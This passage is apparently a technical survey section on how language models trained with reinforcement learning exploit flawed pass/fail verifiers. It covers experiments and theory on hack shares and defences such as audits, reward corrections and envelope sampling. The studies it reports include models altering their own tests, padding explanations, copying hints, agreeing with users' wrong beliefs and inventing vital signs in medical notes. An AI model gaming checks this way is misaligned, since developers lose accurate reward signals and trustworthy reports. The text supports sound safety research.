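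For training, though, repeatability matters less than whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong programs with no apparent pattern, but always gives the same program the same verdict. The exact optimum would exploit these errors, and true correctness would rise no higher than the verifier's precision. But a language model in training almost never writes the same long program twice, so it cannot learn which wrong programs pass, and the errors affect training as if they were random.

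Egashira and colleagues therefore define random and systematic errors differently. An error is random if it is independent of the prompt and the response once we know whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on them, for example because the response contains a certain word. In their tests, a systematic error that the model had essentially no way to exploit only delayed training. The exact formula with fixed errors describes what happens if training finds every wrong response that the verifier accepts, so it can be too pessimistic about errors with no pattern to learn.

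Model judges can fall between the two cases. If a judge's probability of passing a response varies between responses, that probability acts as a graded reward, and the true reward on a single prompt can again rise and then fall. In the example above, a type of wrong answer that passed 95% of the time would eventually displace the correct answers, which pass 90% of the time.

### Does noise change the rate or the outcome?

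*Rate or Fate?* concludes that when GRPO is run without a KL penalty and the verifier is better than chance (J > 0), the verifier's errors change how fast the model learns, but the probability of incorrect solutions still falls to 0. It estimates that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the probability of incorrect solutions stays constant, and if J is negative, it rises to 1.

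The model gives every incorrect approach the same chance of passing, so its errors are random in the sense above. The exact tilt gives the same result in this case. Training without a penalty corresponds to letting λ grow without limit, and Jλ then also grows without limit for any positive J. The conclusion fails when errors are fixed, because true correctness then approaches the verifier's precision. That precision can be low even when J is high. For example, J can be 0.99 while nine out of ten accepted responses are hacks.

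The paper's experiment also used random errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, using groups of eight responses and β = 0. They treated the full test suite's verdict as the truth and flipped it at random, independently for each response. After two passes through the data, they measured single-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems and averaged it over five runs.

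| J | FPR | False-negative rate | Accuracy | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 points |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The boundary at J = 0 is clear. Accuracy barely moved at zero, rose at every positive value and collapsed at −0.1. The collapse is surprisingly large for a J so close to zero. The researchers suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and automatically received a reward of 0, lowering the effective J further.

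The claim about the outcome has less support. The final accuracies differ widely, and the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so we don't know whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The researchers acknowledge this.

The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ, and the verifier with only false negatives did better. The paper links this to its formula for late training, but under that formula errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, which would favor the other verifier. A better explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J divided by that standard deviation. At the base model's accuracy of 12.8%, the verifier with only false negatives passes 4% of responses and the one with only false positives passes 74%. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44, so the first verifier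 gives more than twice the push towards correct responses.

False negatives may not always be less harmful than false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) injected errors at 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates and recorded the highest unit-test reward in each run. This peak was between 0.87 and 0.91 when J was 0.4 or above. It fell to 0.82 and 0.84 in the two runs with J = 0.1, and to 0.78 at J = 0. Swapping the two rates sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the paper warns against concluding from the differences that one kind of error is preferable. Almost all of these figures come from one run each, and using the peak makes an unstable run look better than it was.

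With a KL penalty, even random errors change the outcome. The log-odds of a correct response rise by Jλ, so at the same β, a smaller J gives a lower probability of a correct response at the optimum. If the base model is correct 10% of the time and β = 0.23, a perfect verifier gives 90% correct at the optimum, but random errors with J = 0.5 give only 50%. More training can't close this gap. The gap almost vanishes at the penalties common in practice, because at λ = 200 even J = 0.1 leaves an effective tilt of 20. *Rate or Fate?* derives a similar equilibrium for GRPO with a penalty, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on J.

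Gupta and Joshi use this equilibrium to help explain why random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one study. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, without GRPO's clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

### How an average can rise and then fall

Correctness averaged over prompts can rise and then fall as the tilt gets stronger, even though an exact tilt can't cause this on any single prompt. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the same λ applies to each. On the first, the base model is correct with probability 0.3, and the verifier makes no mistakes. On the second, the base model is correct with probability 0.9, but the verifier fails every correct response and passes a wrong answer that has probability 0.001. This would happen if the answer key contained a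 mistake that the base model occasionally made too.

| λ | First problem: correct | Second problem: correct | Mean correct | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Mean correctness peaks just below λ = 4 and then falls below its starting value, while the pass rate keeps rising. The first problem improves early because its passing responses are common, and the second gets worse late because its accepted error is so rare that λ must reach about 7 before that error has half of the probability. The odds between responses with the same verdict never change on either problem, but a developer who looked only at the averages could easily conclude that the policy had discovered a hack at λ = 5.

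Average correctness can fall under an exact tilt only if J is negative on at least one prompt, which requires the verifier to fail some correct responses. Measuring J on the whole benchmark wouldn't reveal the negative J. Pooling the two problems gives a TPR of 0.25, an FPR of about 0.001 and a J of 0.25, but J on the second problem alone is −0.01.

Conditions that could make J negative on some prompts occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. They also describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and failed 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. The same verifier passed 32% of incorrect responses from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. If it passed 51% of a strong model's correct responses and 83% of its incorrect ones on the same hard prompt, tilting would make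 the model worse.

The drift in pooled responses described in an earlier section affects the hack share too, even with no false negatives. If we pool the accepted responses from the easier and harder prompts above, the hack share rises from 49% to 62% as λ grows. Li and colleagues give the total change as

−Cov(p, hack share) / (average p),

with the covariance taken over prompts. It is positive when prompts with a low pass probability have a high hack share. In their own small multiplication task, the pooled share would rise by 5.7 percentage points under exact tilting alone, so a rise in the pooled figure is weak evidence that training has amplified hacking.

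Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect for repeated sampling. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though the attempts were independent. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the later passes come from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs are wrong.

They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each accepted error. With a penalty of 4, an accepted program has positive expected value only if the precision is above 80%. The straight-line rule then implies that the best policy on a single task is either to keep trying until something passes or not to try at all. Averaged over HumanEval, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

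## What do experiments show about hacking of pass/fail verifiers?

An exact tilt keeps each prompt's hack share (the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong) at its base-model value. Measuring the share before and after training would test this, but this is hard with a language model. Someone has to judge which accepted responses are wrong, and the base model may need thousands of attempts at a hard prompt to produce one accepted response. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by using a task so small that they could list every possible response with its exact probability.

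### Sixty-four multiplication problems

The prompts are the 64 multiplication problems that pair two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses are the 100 strings from 00 to 99. On each prompt, the verifier passes the correct answer and one designated wrong answer, which is not the correct answer to any prompt. The verifier therefore has a false-positive rate of 1 in 99 on every prompt and no false negatives.

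The experiment varies the fraction of its 64 prompts that accept the same wrong answer, which Li and colleagues call the answer's universality. It ranges from 1/64, where each prompt accepts a different wrong answer, to 1, where all the prompts accept the same one.

The base model is a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Supervised training made it good at some of the problems and very bad at others, and 3% of its training target consisted of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The researchers then trained it for 400 policy-gradient steps without a KL penalty, using exact gradients instead of samples, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. Because a developer might not be able to see the true accuracy, they chose the learning rate by pass rate alone, taking the smallest one whose final pass rate was within 0.001 of the best.

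| Policy | Hack share, averaged over prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| Exact tilt, limit of large λ | 0.128 | 0.872 |
| Trained, a different wrong answer on each prompt | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| Trained, the same wrong answer on all prompts | 0.160 | 0.840 |

When the errors were scattered, training removed most of the hacks and left the model more accurate than any exact tilt could be. When all the prompts shared one error, the average hack share ended slightly above the base value, but this result is weak because the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, and without the worst run the average would also be 0.11. The effect of sharing an error across more prompts is much clearer than whether training raises or lowers the hack share when all prompts share it.

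To test whether this dependence comes from shared weights, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the base network and trained each copy on that prompt alone. With one shared network, the hack share rose by 0.021 each time the number of prompts sharing an error doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts, the copies' hack share fell by 0.090 and they answered 95.9% of the problems correctly.

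The copies didn't keep the base model's hack share either. As an earlier section showed, gradient steps favour the likelier of two passing responses, which is the correct answer on most of these prompts. But this drift happens within a prompt and can't depend on what the verifier accepts on other prompts.

### How prompts push one another

Suppose a wrong answer h has some probability on every prompt. When training raises or lowers h on one prompt, it changes weights that the other prompts also use, so h usually becomes more or less likely on them too. To a first approximation, the push that one prompt gives to h elsewhere is proportional to

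(probability of h on that prompt) × (verdict on h − pass rate on that prompt).

The verdict is 1 on prompts where the verifier accepts h and 0 on prompts where it rejects h. Prompts where h is accepted therefore push h up everywhere, and prompts where h is rejected push it down.

A wrong answer h can become more likely early in training and less likely later. For example, suppose 64 prompts all have a pass rate of 0.5 and the model gives h the same probability on each. If the verifier accepts h on 16 of them, the upward pushes on h total 16 × 0.5 = 8 units and the downward pushes total 48 × 0.5 = 24, so h becomes less likely. If the verifier accepts h on 48 of them, the totals are reversed and h becomes more likely. But once the pass rate reaches 0.9, those 48 prompts push h up by only 4.8 units while the other 16 push it down by 14.4, so h becomes less likely.

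In general, this part of the update pushes h up when the share of h's probability that lies on accepting prompts exceeds the pass rate. Strictly, each prompt's probability is also weighted by how similarly the two prompts use the network. The verifier's false-positive rate doesn't appear in this condition. In a separate experiment that varied universality and the false-positive rate over the same eightfold range, universality explained 43% of the variance in how the odds of a hack changed, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

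The base model matters because it determines which prompts h is likely on. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the network to give each wrong answer mostly on the prompts that accept it. For a string that a quarter of the prompts accepted, 68% of its probability was on those prompts, which left little for training to push down on the prompts that rejected it. Li and colleagues then built base models that gave the same wrong string about equally often on every prompt, and varied only which prompts accepted it. With these models, sharing suppressed the hack whenever any prompts rejected it, and amplification appeared only when all of them accepted it.

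The condition covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other. Li and colleagues found that the other effects were about as large, so the condition doesn't predict the level of universality at which suppression turns into amplification.

### Learning rate, optimiser and penalty

The hack share rose with universality in 10 of the 11 combinations of optimiser and learning rate tested, and training diverged in the eleventh. Whether the hack share ended above or below the base value depended on the settings.

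| Training | Change in hack share, scattered errors | Change, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 (the one selected above) | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 sampled responses | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient steps | about −0.08 | about +0.87 |

Tripling Adam's learning rate turned the doubtful increase into a large one in all ten runs. With plain gradient steps, the shared error replaced all other answers and accuracy fell to zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam amplified even the scattered errors, and accuracy in the scattered-error condition fell to 27.5%. Li and colleagues also trained a policy that used a separate table of adjustable scores for each prompt instead of a network. Its hack share changed with the learning rate in the same way, so the learning rate's effect doesn't come from prompts sharing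 parameters.

A KL penalty brings the policy back towards the exact tilt. With scattered errors and β = 0.3, the hack share stayed at its base value and accuracy was 0.821. The tilting formula, applied to the distribution that the base model learned from, also gives an accuracy of 0.82, so it describes the trained model very well in this small setting. Accuracy was higher without the penalty, at 0.978, because the penalty kept hacks that training would otherwise have removed and allowed more failing answers.

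The experiment shows that training doesn't have to inherit the hack share, but it can't show how large the effect is in practice. Its responses are two digits long, so an error shared across prompts is the same string each time. In a language model, a shared error would more likely be a type of mistake, such as copying a hint, that produces different text on each prompt. The researchers also put the errors into the base model, so the policy didn't have to discover them.

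### A pooled hack share rises without any new hacking

Most studies of language models have too few accepted responses per prompt to measure each prompt's hack share, so they pool the accepted responses from all prompts. As the last section explained, a stronger tilt gives hard prompts more weight in the pool, and this can change the pooled hack share a lot. For example, suppose the base model passes on one prompt half the time, and 2% of those passes are hacks. On a second prompt it passes 1% of the time, and 60% of those passes are hacks.

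| λ | Pass rate, first prompt | Pass rate, second prompt | Pooled hack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 31% |

The pooled share grows tenfold while the shares on the individual prompts stay at 2% and 60%. In the multiplication task, the rise of 0.057 mentioned in the last section would take the pooled share from about 0.07 to 0.128, and a researcher who saw only the pooled share would report that hacking had nearly doubled.

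Averaging the per-prompt shares with equal weights avoids the problem. If the data are already pooled, we can weight each prompt's base-model hack share by the trained model's pass rate to get the share the tilt predicts, and count only the difference from that prediction as amplification. Both methods need the base model's hack share on hard prompts, where accepted responses are rare. There is an easier check when the verifier has no false negatives. An exact tilt then can't lower correctness on any prompt, so if true accuracy on the training prompts falls below the base model's by more than noise, the trained model is not an exact tilt of the base model.

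### Language models: inherited or amplified?

Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether RLVR amplifies hacking. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye) and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang) are on one side, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues), *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues) and experiments by Egashira and colleagues are on the other. These figures come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

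| Study | Task | Verifier error | Where the error works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Short Python programs | Weak tests miss some wrong programs | Particular tasks | Training reward inflated by 8.37 points, held-out accuracy different by 0.20 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Programming | Random reversal of all verdicts in up to 15% of groups | Nowhere reliably | Best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run |
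| Helff and colleagues | Inferring logical rules | Checks the predicted labels but not the rule | All tasks | Verifier's score and true reward separate from about step 250 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Programming | The model can alter its own tests | All tasks | Hacks reach 80–90% of responses in the affected models |
| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Passes any response that contains a certain word | All tasks | Accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier |

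Plesner and colleagues' results provide little evidence about inheritance, because a policy can't learn to exploit an error that occurs at random. They bear on the last section's claim that random errors weaken the tilt. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing 15% of whole groups did. One likely reason is that when all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves their rewards equal and gives GRPO no signal, whereas reversing one verdict creates a false difference between them. The same researchers also used models as verifiers, and the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

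Zhang's study is better evidence for inheritance because the errors are fixed and developers use these tests in practice. The tasks' original tests passed 15.3% of the base model's programs that a larger test suite rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. The total probability of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. Under an exact tilt, it would grow in proportion to the pass rate on each task, so a flat total suggests that the hack share held steady or fell.

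A high hacking rate alone doesn't show that training amplified hacking. It is also compatible with inheritance, since even an exact tilt ended with 91% hacks on the last section's harder prompt. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, six models first learned from another model's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 reinforcement learning steps. Their true reward also collapsed, which an exact tilt can't cause if the tests pass every correct program. Among eight models that skipped the worked examples, two learned to hack, but their true reward only levelled off, which is compatible with both explanations.

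The logic experiments are similarly ambiguous. By step 500, the gap between the verifier's score and the true reward was 3.5 points out of 10, and Gupta and Joshi classify the outcome as a plateau. An exact tilt can nearly produce a plateau too, because most new passes late in the process come from hard tasks, where nearly all accepted responses may be hacks.

The results of Egashira and colleagues are harder to reconcile with inheritance. If the verifier still passed every correct answer, an exact tilt could not have produced accuracy as low as 0.6% unless the base model's accuracy was already close to that. Two variations show that a trigger's effect depends on how often the base model produces it and how much it improves the chance of passing. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was a common opening word, and the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.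 The tilting formula gives the second result too if the trigger's successes are random. A wrong answer that passes half the time has an expected reward of 0.5, so correct answers, which always pass, displace it as λ grows.

Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain the disagreement. Altering the tests works on every task, while Zhang's false positives are specific to particular tasks. The other studies in the table fit this explanation, as does a study by Zhu that Gupta and Joshi describe. Zhu replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones, so the rewarded mistake differed from problem to problem. An exact tilt would make the wrong answer dominant on those problems, but replacing every reference answer lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by only 9.8 points. The model evidently learned much that didn't depend on the particular wrong answers.

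Universality still isn't an established explanation. Nobody has measured, in any of these language models, how a hack's probability is divided between prompts where the verifier accepts it and prompts where the verifier rejects it. An exploit that works on every task is also often easier than a correct solution, and ease alone could make it common in the base model. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, so differences between model families remain largely untested.

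### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact standard

These studies estimate true reward with larger test suites or designed checks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) computes it exactly, for the task of explaining the decisions of access-control policies. Each policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine which features were responsible for each decision.

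A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations. Its true score was high if it cited the responsible features and no others. Before training, this score was 0.73 out of 1. The researchers then trained the model for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven kinds of faulty verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Fault | Final true score (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
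| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | Same weakness, with a different formula | 0.69 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language-model judge | Extracts the cited features imperfectly | 0.87 |

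The two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features led the model to pad its explanations. It might cite eight features when three were responsible, and the sufficiency verifier still gave it a score of 0.94. These rewards are graded, so an exact tilt can also favour padding if padded explanations score higher. The padding therefore shows that the policy exploits a systematic fault, but it doesn't test whether training preserves the odds between equally rewarded responses.

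The outcome-only verifier is the pass/fail case. The model almost always stated the right decision from the start of training, so nearly every response passed, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. An exact tilt would leave the quality of the reasons unchanged, and the final score of 0.714 (standard error 0.024) is consistent with that. In a replication with a different software framework, one outcome-only run finished 0.094 below the model trained on the exact score. Arunkumar and colleagues interpret this as drift that the verifier couldn't detect. Part of the gap may be improvement that only the other model made.

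They propose auditing a verifier before training by measuring how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. This error rate was 50.4% for the outcome-only verifier, about chance, and 20.8% for the sufficiency verifier. Damage in training increased with the error rate, and for a given rate it was greater when the verifier tended to overrate explanations than when it tended to underrate them. The replication found a difference in the same direction, but the size of the damage didn't replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier was 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replication runs. The researchers ruled out several possible causes of this discrepancy but didn't find the actual one.

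### When does hacking grow, and can training data reveal it?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for the hack share to grow under exact gradient steps, with no false negatives. They divide responses into correct ones, hacks and failures. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. If q is the pooled hack share, it grows when

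(s_hack − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_fail) + q × |s_hack − s_correct|² > 0.

The second term is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share favours further growth. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when changes that make correct responses more likely relative to failures also make hacks more likely relative to correct responses.

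With one response of each kind and a separate score for each, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The hack share then grows only if it is already above one half, which is the same drift towards the likelier response as before. Shared parameters can remove this threshold. In a simulation where responses shared features, the hack share grew from 0.3. Correctness rose at first, because the pass rate was also rising, and then fell. When the hack share started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout, and when it started at 0.1, correctness rose throughout.

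q pools all prompts, so it can grow even if the hack share doesn't grow on any single prompt. A fall in correctness is less ambiguous. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls when the loss from the growing hack share exceeds the gain from the rising pass rate.

They also prove that, in general, hacks can't be detected from the training record, even if it contains every response, verdict and gradient. They compare two worlds with the same verifier. In one, all accepted responses are correct, and in the other, some are wrong. If the same training procedure runs in both with the same random numbers, the first responses are identical, so the verdicts, the updates and everything that follows are too. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same answer in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the hacks in the second.

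By the same argument, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks. We can swap which responses are correct and which are hacks without changing any verdict, so an update that reduces hacks in one case reduces correct responses in the other. This also applies to the KL penalty. A developer can use the record to check whether passing responses have kept their base-model odds, but not whether a change in those odds favours hacks.

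The proof concerns guarantees that must hold whichever answers are correct. Someone who understands the task can rule out many of those possibilities, for example by reading a program and seeing that it merely stores the expected outputs.

### Using audits to correct training

An audit supplies the missing information by checking some of the accepted responses for correctness. Moya and colleagues use the results to estimate the direction that lowers the probability of hacks. They then remove the part of this direction that would change how fast the pass rate rises. With no false negatives, every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

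One experiment tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model had supervised training on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% failures, then 20 rounds of GRPO.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
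| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted responses audited | not given here | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | not given here | 95.2% |

If the model started out matching its supervised mixture, an exact tilt would have brought the share of correct responses close to 50%. Instead, GRPO made almost all responses hacks, as Li and colleagues' account would predict for a shortcut that works on every prompt. The correction did much better than an exact tilt would have, because the audits added information that was not in the verdicts.

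The task probably suits the correction because all the hacks copy the hint, so auditing some of them gives a direction that reduces the rest. Partial audits may help less when hacks have less in common. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also be expensive if each audit needed an expert. Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one on some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, doing this every ten steps turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required doing it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

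Another option is to repair the verifier, and Li and colleagues' results suggest starting with errors shared across prompts. Their verifier accepted two errors for each multiplication prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. They compared removing the shared error with removing all the prompt-specific ones. Each repair eliminates 64 pairs of a prompt and a wrong answer, so counting errors would not distinguish them. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the prompt-specific ones removed. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. A policy with a separate table for each prompt had a gap of 6 points, so parameter sharing across prompts clearly contributed to the 38-point gap but not necessarily to the 7.8-point gap at the lower learning rate.

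### Noise corrections and envelope sampling

Cai, Wang and colleagues, whose formula for random verdicts appeared in the last section, also propose correcting the reward for known error rates. One version replaces the verdict with

(verdict − FPR) / J.

The corrected reward averages 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, provided the verifier's errors are random. With TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.2, a pass receives 1.14 and a fail receives −0.29. Under an exact tilt, the correction returns the tilt's strength from Jλ to λ, its value without noise. A second version needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected responses to another verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised a benchmark score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, and that gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

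These corrections can't remove a fixed hack. A hack and a correct response that both pass get the same corrected reward of 1.14, so an exact tilt leaves the odds between them unchanged. In Zhu's experiments with wrong reference answers, the second version failed even when it used the true error rates.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a different error, where a judge is accurate on typical responses but overrates a few rare ones. They assume that training produces an exact tilt, and ask which responses an expert should label so that the developer can repair the judge before training. Random samples from the base model rarely include the overrated responses. They instead consider all the reward functions close to the judge's and find, for each response, the highest probability it would have under a tilt towards any of them. They scale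 these values to add up to one, which gives the envelope distribution, and draw the responses to label from it. This distribution resembles the policy that training on the unrepaired judge would produce, but gives more weight to that policy's less likely responses.

One experiment used questions where the user states a wrong belief, with a judge that rewards agreement. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and an exact tilt towards the judge with λ = 4 raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on base-model responses, but was 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope samples. Labelling every answer that mattered took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

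Their other experiment used actual training, on notes that a language model wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated those with invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues repaired the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Another language model labelled the notes, although ideally physicians would have done so.

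Envelope sampling is less useful with a pass/fail verifier if training is an exact tilt. Rare hacks can't overtake correct responses that also pass, so a sample of the base model's passing responses already contains hacks in the proportions they will have after training. A developer could label the same number of passing responses on each prompt and average the hack shares. This estimate becomes unsafe when training departs from the tilt. If a shared error makes up 2% of the base model's accepted responses, a sample of 20 will contain no examples of it two times out of three. In the multiplication task, plain gradient steps raised a shared error from about 13% of accepted responses to 100%.
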